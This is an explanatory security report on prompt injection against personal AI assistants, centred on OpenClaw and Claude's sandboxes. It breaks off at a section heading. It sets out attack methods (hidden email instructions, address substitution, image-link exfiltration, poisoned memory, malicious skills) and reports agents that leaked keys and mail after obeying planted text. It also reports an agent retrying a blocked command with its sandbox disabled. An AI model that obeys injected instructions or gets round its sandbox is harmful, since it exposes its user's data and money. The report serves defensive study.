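# Securing personal AI assistants against malicious data flows

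## How a personal assistant can be turned against its user

A personal AI assistant is a program that does errands for one person through that person's own accounts. It reads and answers mail, keeps a calendar, finds files, and books and pays for things. It uses a large language model, which takes in and generates text. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input and carries out the actions that its output calls for. Assistants vary a good deal in how much they can access, and OpenClaw, which runs with its user's access, is one of the more permissive. Many assistants also connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a user combine, say, one supplier's mail tool with another supplier's payment tool.

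The access that makes a personal assistant useful also makes it dangerous. Anyone who knows a user's email address can send them text, and an assistant that reads the user's mail passes that text to a model whose output can move files and money. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot, that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft patched the flaw, but assistants of this kind commonly share the underlying weakness.

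### The loop

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe an agent as a model that works for a user by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The user types a request. The harness places it in the model's context (the text the model receives), along with the developer's standing instructions and a description of each available tool.
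2. The model generates either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured instruction such as `send_email` with a recipient, a subject and an attachment.
3. The harness recognises the tool call and executes it with the user's credentials.
4. The harness adds the result to the context: the text of a message, perhaps, or the contents of a file.
5. The model runs again on the longer context and generates the next tool call or the final reply.

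In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) mentions that he wrote his own simplified version in a few dozen lines of Python. The model doesn't run any calls itself, so ordinary software can inspect a call between steps 2 and 3 and refuse to run it. The risk arises at step 4, when text written by a stranger is added to the same context as the user's request.

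### Instructions and data in one stream

Language models work directly on text and lack a formal way to distinguish instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, *AgentDojo*, 2024). Databases once had a similar problem. A program would paste a customer's name into the text of a database command, and if the name contained command syntax, the database would run it. Prepared statements fixed this by having the program send the command with blanks in it and the values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. *StruQ* (2024) draws this comparison and points out that models still receive instructions and data mixed in one string. It proposes training models to take the two through separate inputs.

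This kind of training makes a model less likely to follow planted text but doesn't rule it out. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a check that correctly refuses 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and attackers can search for wording that gets through. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) writes that catching 95% of attacks, as some products advertise, is a failing grade in web security.

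A developer also cannot have the model ignore every instruction in outside content, because a tool's documentation is outside content and an agent has to follow it to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is summarising an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects, and finds that the issue depends on another one. The user would want the agent to read both. This differs from an attack in where the new direction came from and how far it departs from the task, but neither is marked in the text.

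Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the assistant's prompt. In an indirect injection, as *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) defines it, the attacker has no access to the prompt and embeds the text in a document, email or web page that the model takes in while working for someone else. Indirect injection is the main worry for a personal assistant because the person typing the prompts is usually the user, who would be the victim of an attack. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a person persuades a model to produce something its maker forbids. He complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as a problem of embarrassing output.

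### One request, two attacks

Suppose a user tells the assistant to "read today's mail and send Alice the report she asked for". Alice, a colleague, wrote that morning to ask for the quarterly report. The day's mail also includes a stranger's message that looks like a dull newsletter but contains more text in white letters on a white background. The user would never notice this hidden text, but the model receives it like any other text.

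In variant A, the hidden text is an instruction to send a different file, the user's tax return, to an outside address. If the model complies, the harness executes one more `send_email` call than the user wanted. In variant B, the hidden text is a false notice that Alice has changed her address, and the new address belongs to the attacker. The assistant then uses the right tool to send a single message with the right report attached, but the message goes to the attacker instead of Alice.

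In security engineering, a source is a place where untrusted or private data enters a system, and a sink is a place where that data can have an effect or leave. Here the mailbox and the file store are sources, and `send_email` is a sink. Confidentiality means that private data reaches only permitted parties. Integrity, in this setting, means that untrusted data does not decide or alter sensitive actions. Both variants violate both properties, but variant B is much harder to spot because a rule that permits the assistant to send mail, and to send this report, would not block it.

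Some sinks are less obvious than a mail tool. Willison's 2023 post describes how an assistant can leak data by displaying an image. The image's web address can contain the stolen text, and the user's device requests that address from the attacker's server. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a malicious message caused the assistant to search for private data and encode it in a harmless-looking link. The data leaked when the user clicked the link. An attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac used the app's long-term memory first as a sink for injected instructions and then as a source of them, so the app kept sending the user's conversations to the attacker.

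### The lethal trifecta

In a 2025 post, Willison gives users a rule of thumb for judging such risks, which is to watch for a combination of three capabilities he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an assistant that has all three into fetching the user's private data and sending it to them. Willison warns that MCP makes it easy to combine these capabilities by accident, and that a single tool can provide all three. For instance, a GitHub tool could read public issues, which anyone may file, read the user's private code repositories, and publish proposed changes containing private data.

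He advises users to avoid the combination. That is sound, but it rules out the mail request above, which requires the assistant to read a private report, use a mailbox open to strangers, and send something. The rule is also aimed at data theft, so an assistant with only part of the trifecta can still fail on integrity. For example, a message could get it to delete the user's mail without sending out any private data.

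The usual fallback is to ask the user before each risky action. Willison expected this to fail because people would tire of the prompts and click "OK" as fast as they can. It would work poorly against Variant B even with an attentive user, because the dialog would show the expected report being sent to an address containing Alice's name.

### Two models, one of them quarantined

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, stores each piece of untrusted text under a name such as `$VAR1` and gives the privileged model only the name. For example, if the user wants the latest email summarised, the privileged model requests the email, which is stored as `$VAR1`. It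 then requests a summary of `$VAR1`, which is stored as `$VAR2`, and tells the controller to display `$VAR2` without having seen the email or the summary. The one exception Willison allows is when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

For the mail request, the privileged model would fetch the day's messages and have the quarantined model extract the report's file name and the address to send it to. It would then call `send_email` with the names of the variables that hold these values. Variant A fails because the hidden text reaches only a model without tools, so the extra call is never made. Variant B still works, because the quarantined model returns the attacker's address and the controller stores it, then fills it in as the recipient without the privileged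 model seeing it. The file name is exposed in the same way, so an attacker who can change both values still gets the tax return through the call the user asked for.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes this weakness in agents that fix their plan in advance. The sequence of calls is safe, but an injection can still manipulate their inputs. The easy fix for this request is to take Alice's address from the user's contacts. Many errands have no such fix. To pay a bill, for example, an assistant must get the amount and the account number from the bill.

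Willison called his own scheme "pretty bad", because it complicates software and because one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. In April 2025 he added that Google DeepMind's paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* had identified a potential flaw in the scheme and described a more developed system, CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that CaMeL's privileged model writes the plan as a Python program and leaves untrusted data to the quarantined model. CaMeL also enforces rules about which data may reach which tool call. These rules, known as information-flow control, are the part of CaMeL relevant to variant B, and they come from much older work.

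### Older ideas: privileges, lattices and taint

Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975, and phone permissions are a familiar example. A developer builds an app for a fixed purpose, and others can compare the permissions it requests with its code. An assistant has no fixed purpose, so the permissions it needs depend on the request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The assistant needs access only to that issue and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the assistant needs different permissions, and by then its context may already contain a stranger's text.

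For the mail request, least privilege would give the assistant access only to today's mail and one report, and let it send only one message, to Alice. This would stop variant A because the assistant couldn't access the tax return. Whether it would stop variant B depends on what source the system uses to identify "Alice". Many systems grant far more access than this. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports on two large agent systems that both let agents run arbitrary code with excessive privileges, unrestricted file access and open outbound connections.

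Permissions control who may open a file, but not where its contents go afterwards. Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* addresses this by giving every piece of data a security class. The classes are ordered, and *a* ≤ *b* means that information may flow from class *a* to class *b*. Any two classes have a least upper bound, written *a* ⊔ *b*, which is the lowest class that both may flow into. Whatever a program computes from data of classes *a* and *b* gets the class *a* ⊔ *b*. If the two classes are public and private, with public ≤ private, then anything computed partly from private data counts as private and may not flow to a public place.

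The same mathematics covers integrity if the order is trusted ≤ untrusted. Trusted data may flow into an untrusted result, but anything computed from untrusted data is untrusted. Suppose the harness requires a trusted recipient for every `send_email` call. In variant B, the address was computed from a set of messages that included the stranger's, so it is untrusted and the harness blocks the call. The harness would also block the call if Alice really had changed her address and written to say so. When labels spread so widely that harmless actions need approval too, security researchers call it overtainting.

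TaintDroid, which William Enck and colleagues presented in 2010, brought label tracking to ordinary phone apps. They modified the part of Android that executes app code so that each variable carried a taint label, a tag recording which kinds of private data had gone into it, such as location, contacts or the phone's identifiers. When the app combined two values, the result received the labels of both. When labelled data reached the network, the system reported it. Enck and colleagues ran 30 popular apps and found 68 possible misuses of private data in 20 of them. The tracking slowed a processor-heavy test by 14%. TaintDroid followed data that an app copied or computed with, but deliberately did not track information that leaked through the app's choices, as when a program tests a secret and sends "1" or "0" accordingly.

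Data is easier to track through a phone app than through a language model, because each instruction in the app has known inputs, while any word in a model's context may influence any word of its output. The cautious rule is to give the output every label in the context, but then a single email from a stranger makes all the output that follows untrusted. FIDES and NeuroTaint, which track untrusted text through a model, are attempts to avoid this.

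### What "Security of AI Agents" proposed

*Security of AI Agents* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines each part of an agent from a system-security perspective and proposes defences for each. For agents that serve many people, it recommends sessions like those used by websites. The service gives each conversation an identifier and stores its history under it, so that one person's data and commands do not end up in another person's conversation.

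Their next proposal was the sandbox, an environment that limits the files, processes and network a program can reach. To show the need for one, they built BashAgent, which gave the model gpt-3.5-turbo a command line, and set it 95 malicious tasks. The model generated attack commands for 90 of them, and 76 of the attacks succeeded on an unprotected machine. None succeeded inside a suitably configured container. The results are good evidence that refusals were a poor safeguard, at least in a model of that generation. They are weaker evidence about the mail request, because the malicious instructions came through the prompt and the damage was to the machine. An assistant that has to send mail needs a mail tool that works from inside its sandbox, and both variants use that tool.

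One proposal for protecting private data is encryption that lets a model handle values it cannot read. One scheme has the property E(*m*[*i*…*j*]) = E(*m*)[*i*…*j*], so the last four characters of an encrypted card number are the encrypted form of its last four digits. On 100 random tasks of cutting out part of a string, gpt-4-turbo succeeded 55% of the time with encoded text and 57% with plain text, though the test used a simple letter substitution in place of real encryption. For sums and products, the proposal uses homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The same model scored 89% on these, against 94% on plain numbers. The drop in success was modest in both tests, but the approach only suits tasks in which the meaning of the data does not matter, since a model cannot work out from an encrypted message which report Alice wants.

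The threat model used by He et al. (their statement of what attackers can do) leaves out a good deal. They assume that the agent takes in and produces only text, which excludes instructions hidden in images, and that the programs it runs are free of flaws such as buffer overflows. They also assume that the server is secure, so they don't consider an intruder on the host or a dishonest operator. Omega tries to remove that assumption by running cloud agents in encrypted virtual machines. He et al. discuss mostly attacks by users and malicious tools, and give little attention to a legitimate mail tool that delivers a malicious message. They note that text planted in usernames or self-descriptions could mislead a model that is choosing a recipient, which is very close to variant B, but none of their defences addresses this.

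### How researchers score attacks and defences

AgentDojo, the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, tests agents that use tools in simulated accounts. A user task is a request in plain language, such as paying a bill. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark plants text meant to achieve that goal in places the agent will read, such as email bodies. The first version paired 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 test cases in office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairings. Fixed code, rather than a model, then checks the state of the accounts to produce three scores: utility without attack (the share of user tasks completed), utility under attack, and the attack success rate (the share of cases in which the attacker's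 goal was achieved).

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argued in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo's tasks are too predictable. By their count, only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, so a defence can score well by holding the agent to its initial plan. Their benchmark has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, and 560 attack cases. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent has to follow. Tasks take 7.1 steps on average, against about 3.5 in AgentDojo. AgentDyn uses the same three scores as AgentDojo, and they have to be read together, since CaMeL let no attack through on AgentDyn but also completed no tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) adds that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks, which may partly explain why it completed none.

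Li and colleagues concede that their attacks are relatively weak against the newest models. They also told the agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation, so the benchmark doesn't reward an agent for checking with the user at the right moment. Both benchmarks pair each attacker goal with every user task in its group, so the goals have to work independently of the task, like the extra message in variant A. A variant B attack, which alters one value inside the user's own request, has to fit that request. Many tasks leave room for such an attack. *AutoDojo* classes 30 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks as "param-open", apparently meaning that the request settles the action but leaves the agent to find one of its inputs. A low attack success rate on either benchmark is therefore better evidence about variant A than about variant B.

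## OpenClaw, an assistant that runs with its user's access

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that people install on their own computer or on a rented server. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, launched it in December 2025 as Clawdbot. According to Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* (2026), it collected over 20,000 stars on GitHub within a day in late January. Anthropic objected that the name was too close to Claude, its own model, so Steinberger changed it to Moltbot. A few days later the project became OpenClaw. Many early reports therefore call it Clawdbot or Moltbot.

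### The gateway and what it can reach

OpenClaw's central program is the gateway, which runs continuously and acts as a harness. It holds the connections to chat services, the settings and the credentials, according to *The trust boundary*, a page of OpenClaw's official documentation. The user writes to the assistant in a chat app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. The gateway passes the message to the user's chosen language model and executes the tool calls the model returns.

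OpenClaw's *Security* describes the agent's main tools. One runs any shell command the user could type into a terminal. Another operates a real browser, and if that browser is logged in to the user's bank or mail, the agent can act there too. The `cron` tool schedules jobs that keep running after the conversation that created them has ended. The owner can also pair the gateway with other machines, such as a Mac, which lets the agent run commands on them.

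OpenClaw keeps its long-term memory, configuration and skills as files on disk, mostly in plain Markdown. A skill is a folder of instructions, often with code, for a particular kind of task. People share skills on ClawHub, a public catalogue. Since the agent can write files, it can change the text it will later receive as memory or instructions, so an attack can outlast the conversation in which it began. A typical installation also has all of the lethal trifecta.

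### What is on by default

The maintainers assume one trusted person per gateway. If several people can message an agent, they all share its access. In the documentation, the maintainers tell owners to run separate gateways if they don't want this. Most of the defaults follow from this assumption. The table lists the most relevant ones, as documented between July and September 2026.

| What the setting governs | Default |
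|---|---|
| Shell commands | The agent runs them on the gateway's own machine without asking |
| Sandbox for tools | Off |
| Connections to the gateway | Only from the same machine, and only with a token or password |
| Chat messages from strangers | The agent ignores the sender until the owner approves a pairing code |
| Other people's words in a quoted or forwarded chat message | The model receives them |
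| Browser | The agent uses a separate profile and cannot open addresses on private networks |
| Changes by the agent to OpenClaw's own settings | Only a short list, such as the choice of model |

By default, OpenClaw is fairly strict about who can talk to the agent but loose about what the agent can do afterwards. The defaults may have become looser since early February 2026, when depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) reported that OpenClaw asked the user before running dangerous commands by default. The later documentation calls running them without prompts an intentional choice for a single trusted owner.

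OpenClaw offers isolation, but owners have to turn it on. They can run the whole gateway inside a container, or leave the gateway on the machine and run only the tools in a sandbox. The usual sandbox has no network access, a read-only system and an unprivileged user account. By default, its tools work in a separate folder and cannot reach the agent's own. But when only the tools run there, the gateway stays outside, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, and it keeps the chat connections and credentials. The `tools.elevated` setting also lets approved senders have commands run outside the sandbox.

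OpenClaw has failed through ordinary flaws in its code, malicious skills, and text that steers the model. Press coverage in early 2026 often did not distinguish between these problems, although fixing one does little to prevent the others.

### A flaw in the control panel

CVE-2026-25253 is an ordinary software flaw of the kind that web applications have had for decades. The owner manages the gateway through a control panel in the browser. The panel accepted the address of a gateway as part of a link, saved it, and connected to it at once, sending along the token that proves the owner's identity. A researcher at the security firm depthfirst, whose automated scan had flagged this behaviour, combined it with a second bug to build a complete attack:

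1. The victim opens the attacker's web page, which opens the control panel in the background with a link that names the attacker's server as the gateway. The panel sends the token there.
2. The attacker cannot reach a gateway on the victim's home computer directly, but the victim's browser can. The gateway did not check which website a connection came from, so a script on the attacker's page could connect to it and present the stolen token.
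3. The token carries administrator rights. The script turns off the approval prompts, then changes a setting so that commands run on the machine itself and not in a container.
4. The script runs a command of the attacker's choice.

The attack does not involve the language model, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented it. The sandbox did not prevent it either, because anyone with the token could switch it off. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, confirms that the attack worked on gateways that accepted only local connections. The maintainers quickly fixed the flaw by making the panel require the user's confirmation before connecting to a new gateway. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the official record, lists every version before 2026.1.29 as affected.

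A widely repeated figure of 17,500 vulnerable installations comes from *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), which the scanning firm Hunt.io published on 3 February. The firm searched its database of internet scans for pages titled "Clawdbot Control", "Moltbot Control" or "OpenClaw Control" and got 17,590 results. The figure is best read as the number of control panels visible from the internet that week. It may include copies patched against CVE-2026-25253, since a page title doesn't show whether the owner has installed the patch, and it leaves out every home installation that the attack could reach through a browser. The report also attributes the flaw to an export function that gave out stored keys without a login, which matches neither the official record nor depthfirst's analysis.

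Other counts vary widely. Techzine reported that a scan by the firm SecurityScorecard found control panels at 28,663 internet addresses, with 12,812 instances open to remote takeover. On 12 February, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) gave the same firm's newer total of more than 135,000 and called it a sharp jump from counts reported the same day. Wider scanning probably explains more of that jump than new users do.

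An exposed installation could be compromised even without this flaw. Kaspersky describes how the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly got into one, found API keys and months of chat history, and could run commands as administrator. The gateway trusted any connection from its own machine, and some owners had put it behind another server that relayed visitors to it, which made every visitor appear local. According to the current documentation, the gateway requires a login by default and does not treat relayed visitors as local unless the owner has listed the relaying server.

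The figure of 512 vulnerabilities has weaker support. Kaspersky attributed it to a late-January audit and said eight of the vulnerabilities were rated critical, but it linked to a post in a Facebook group instead of the audit. Totals of that size usually come from automated scanners, which flag suspicious patterns in code whether or not an attacker can reach them.

The maintainers' count is more informative, though they are judging their own product. On OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger wrote that the project had received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. It published 535 of them as genuine and closed 746 as invalid. Of 109 reports marked critical, it published 14. The project published fewer reports than it received partly because the maintainers do not count a prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it also gets around a login, a policy or a sandbox. The 535 would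 not include an attack in which an email causes the agent to leak a file using the access its owner gave it.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Anyone who installs a skill is trusting whoever wrote it. The security firm Koi (2026) had an OpenClaw agent audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. They classified 341 skills as malicious and traced 335 of them to what looked like a single campaign.

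Most of these skills had professional-looking documentation and no attack code. A "Prerequisites" section in the documentation told the user to download a program or paste a command into the terminal. On a Mac, the command fetched a password stealer that criminals rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects browser data, keychain passwords, crypto wallets and files from the desktop. The tool sandbox doesn't protect against this, because a command the user pastes into the terminal runs outside it.

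A few skills carried the attack in their own code. Two that searched a betting market worked as promised, but around line 180 they contained an instruction to download and run a script from the attacker's server. OpenClaw's standard sandbox should block this because it has no network access. A third skill posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address. The sandbox would make that harder too, but a weather tool needs network access, so an owner who wants one has to allow some outbound connections.

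The malicious share was 12% in Koi's figures. By 16 February the firm had found 824 malicious skills, but the catalogue had grown to more than 10,700, so the share had fallen to about 8%. Some press reports give a higher figure of about 20%. The closest to that is Bitdefender's figure, reported by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, of approximately 17% of the skills Bitdefender analysed in the platform's first few weeks. These percentages describe a catalogue at a given moment and do not show how many people installed anything harmful. Koi and Bitdefender both sell security products.

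ClawHub now scans and moderates skills. Steinberger wrote at the end of April that his team had closed over 700 moderation cases in a month, around 460 of them appeals from authors whose work the automated check had wrongly flagged. But malicious skills have kept coming, and Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, was still recording detections in the first half of June 2026. OpenClaw itself does not block dangerous code when the owner installs a skill or plugin, although owners can supply their own checking program.

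### Instructions in the mail

An attacker can inject prompts through email without a software bug or a malicious download. Kaspersky describes two demonstrations. Matvey Kukuy, who runs Archestra.AI, sent an email with planted instructions to an inbox connected to OpenClaw and asked the agent to check the mail. The agent handed over a private key from the computer. William Peltomäki sent himself an email whose instructions caused his agent to leak other emails from his mailbox without asking for confirmation. Both resemble variant A. Kaspersky does not give the model or the number of attempts in either case, so the demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

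The pairing code for strangers does not protect against instructions in an email, because it only controls who can start a chat with the agent. An email reaches the model as the result of a tool call that the owner asked for. The maintainers warn in OpenClaw's documentation that web pages, attachments and pasted logs can also carry instructions, even if only the owner can message the agent. They advise owners to assume that the model can be manipulated and to limit the damage in advance.

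OpenClaw wraps outside content in markers that label it as untrusted, though this works only if the model treats the content accordingly. It also strips out certain strings that some self-hosted models would interpret as the start of a new speaker's turn, so that a web page cannot use them to forge a message from the system.

The maintainers also suggest a "reader agent" without dangerous tools, which summarises untrusted content and passes the summary to the main agent. This looks like Willison's quarantined model, except that OpenClaw's main agent receives the text of the summary and not just a variable name. Any instruction left in the summary therefore still reaches a model with tools. The summary would probably include a false notice that Alice has changed her address, as in variant B, because a good summary of the day's mail should report such a change.

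An attacker can also try to make an injection persist by having the agent write to memory or schedule a job. OpenClaw bars senders other than the owner from using the `cron` tool and the tool that changes settings. That rule seems unlikely to apply when the owner asks the agent to read mail and a message contains the malicious instruction, which may be why the documentation recommends denying both tools to any agent that handles untrusted content.

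### What the maintainers have fixed

By late 2026, OpenClaw's developers had closed many of the security holes that drew attention in January and February. Besides the fixes to the control panel and the relaying servers, Steinberger lists fixes for authentication, approval handling and sandbox escapes. He also describes replacing credentials in prompts and logs with references, so that the model has fewer secrets to leak.

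Earlier versions of OpenClaw let the agent change any configuration setting that wasn't on a forbidden list. The list omitted some settings that affected how commands ran and where credentials went, and changes to them could survive a restart. According to OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, version 2026.4.23 instead lets the agent change only the settings on a short approved list, and the gateway rejects all other changes. A prompt injection can therefore no longer make the agent use its configuration tool to loosen its own restrictions.

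In September, OpenClaw's defaults still allowed shell access without prompts and included no sandbox, and these two settings account for most of the harm an injection can do. In a blog post, Steinberger complains that *Agents of Chaos*, a paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, gave those agents broad shell access and no sandbox and then presented the results as what ordinary users get. His complaint has some merit, because the researchers had also disabled guardrails. But the documentation published since then describes shell access without prompts and no sandbox as the standard setup.

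### Six thousand emails to one assistant

An OpenClaw agent did well in the best-known public test of one against hostile email. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a website, hackmyclaw.com, that invited anyone to email Irarrázaval's assistant, Fiu, and try to get it to reveal the contents of `secrets.env`. Fiu ran on a rented server with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. A few lines in its instructions told it never to reveal that file, alter its own files, run commands from emails or send data elsewhere because an email asked it to.

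More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails. They posed as administrators and auditors, invented emergencies, and wrote in several languages. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. The secret never leaked. Irarrázaval had expected prompt injection to be much easier and became less worried about it, though he still wouldn't give an agent arbitrary permissions.

All 6,000 emails failed, but they were not independent tries. If they had been, and all at the same level of skill, the success rate would be below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. At first Fiu processed the mail in batches, and an obvious attack at the top of a batch made it treat everything below as suspect. Irarrázaval noticed this and switched to a fresh context for each email. But around the 500th message, Fiu had also written in its memory that the number of emails suggested a coordinated security exercise. Irarrázaval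 does not mention removing the note, so it may have made Fiu more cautious with later emails. A real attacker's email would arrive among ordinary mail, with no such warning.

The attackers also got little feedback. Fiu could send mail, and persuading it to answer was part of the challenge, but Irarrázaval had told it not to reply because replying to everyone would have cost too much. Someone whose email failed usually couldn't tell whether it had come close. Irarrázaval thinks an attack over 20 exchanges is more dangerous than 20 single attempts, and he would have let Fiu answer every message if he'd had unlimited credits.

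The test had only one target, which the instructions explicitly told Fiu to protect. A personal assistant's secrets are scattered through its owner's mail and files, and nobody can list them all in a prompt. Fiu also had no tasks to carry out. An agent that ignored all its mail would have achieved the same perfect score, whereas a useful one has to act on some of what it reads, such as Alice's request for a report. The result is good evidence that a strong model with a short, specific instruction will resist blunt requests for a known secret, but it has little bearing on the false address in variant B.

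### EchoLeak and the limits of a sandbox

EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, makes a useful comparison because Copilot is a hosted service. Microsoft runs it, and the attack required no program to run on the user's machine. In general terms, the data took this route:

1. An outsider sends an email to someone who uses Copilot. It sits in the mailbox like any other message.
2. The user later asks Copilot a question. Copilot searches the user's mail and files for relevant material, and the outsider's email enters the model's context alongside private documents.
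3. The planted text causes the model to write an answer with a web address in it, and the address contains some of the private data.
4. The application displays the answer and requests that address automatically, as it would to load an image. The data leaves with the request.

Every step of EchoLeak used a normal function of the product: receiving mail, searching it, answering a question and displaying the answer. A sandbox around a shell on the user's machine would not have affected the attack, because it never used a shell. Tighter limits on where the application could send requests would have helped if every allowed address was safe.

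OpenClaw's tool sandbox should help against Kukuy's attack but not Peltomäki's. Kukuy's attack took a key stored on the computer. With the sandbox on and the key outside it, the agent's file and shell tools should have been unable to read the key. Peltomäki's attack took emails from a mailbox that the agent had permission to read. A sandboxed agent still needs the mail connection to handle mail, so the same instructions can still make the agent misuse it. The sandbox has even less to block in variant B, where the agent opens the report it was asked to send and makes a single, permitted call to the mail tool.

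## Sandboxes around Claude, and how data still left them

Anthropic sells three products in which Claude can take actions as well as answer questions. Claude.ai is a chat service that can also run code, Claude Code is a programming assistant, and Claude Cowork does general office work on the user's computer. *How we contain Claude across products*, which Anthropic's engineers published in May 2026, describes how they confine each product and where the confinement failed.

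Willison (2026) complained in a short post that sandboxing products rarely come with thorough documentation, and praised Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, whose title the post shares, as an exception. Anthropic does not seem to have revised its account. InfoQ's July 2026 summary, *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork*, gives the same designs, incidents and figures. But the products have changed since, and Anthropic has published newer figures on other pages.

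### Containers, process sandboxes and virtual machines

All three products use isolation methods older than AI agents. Most of these methods depend on the kernel, the core of an operating system. A program can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, which can deny the request.

A process sandbox is a set of rules that the kernel applies to one program and anything that program starts. A container also gives the program its own view of the files and other running programs, but it normally shares the host machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let the program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware provided by a program called a hypervisor. Code inside the virtual machine would usually have to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor to reach the host.

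| Product | Where Claude's code runs | What enforces the boundary | What the code can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | A gVisor container | Temporary files for that session |
| Claude Code, with its sandbox on | The user's computer | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | Most files to read, the project folder to write, approved network addresses |
| Claude Cowork, as of May 2026 | The user's computer | A virtual machine under Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor | Folders the user connects, approved network addresses |

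For claude.ai, Anthropic chose gVisor, which handles most of a container's requests itself, so the code inside has less contact with the real kernel. The container mainly protects Anthropic's servers, and its customers from one another. The container's files disappear when the session ends. This setup is safe for the user's computer, but Claude can't work on the files stored there.

According to Claude Code's sandboxing documentation as of May 2026, users turn on the sandbox with the `/sandbox` command. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless the user has configured it to treat this as an error. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. A separate permission system covers Claude's built-in file tools and any MCP tools.

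Limits on file access and network access depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with open network access could send out the user's private keys, and that an agent able to change any file could alter the system to gain network access. Claude Code limits where a program may send data, which is called egress control. A sandboxed command has no direct internet connection and can reach only a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox, which checks the requested server's name against an approved list. If the server is not on the list, Claude Code asks the user. The proxy does not decrypt the traffic, so it cannot check what the command is sending.

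### Approval fatigue

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. This seemed reasonable for programmers, who can usually tell what a command will do. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed approval fatigue, with people paying less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Its usage data showed that users approved about 93% of prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

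Most of the commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. An experiment that Anthropic reported in August gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

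The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces the prompts. Fatigue is the most likely reason for the fall from 17% to 5%, though people who approve everything quickly would also get through more prompts. Real users do examine larger questions, rejecting 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

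Many users had stopped answering the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let shell commands run without approval, and most of those rules allowed almost anything. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupted the agent more. Anthropic's engineers doubt that this kind of supervision will keep working as commands get longer and people run several agents at once.

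Anthropic's first remedy was the sandbox. Commands that stay inside it can run without a permission prompt, which cut the number of prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. That figure doesn't measure attacks. The sandbox is meant to improve safety by giving users fewer prompts to examine and limiting the damage that commands running without one can do.

The remaining prompts still matter, because approving one of them can let a command run outside the sandbox. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may retry it with a setting called `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`. Claude Code then asks the user for permission, and a tired user may approve. Owners can disable this setting, but doing so breaks some tools that cannot run in a sandbox.

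### What moved out of Cowork's virtual machine

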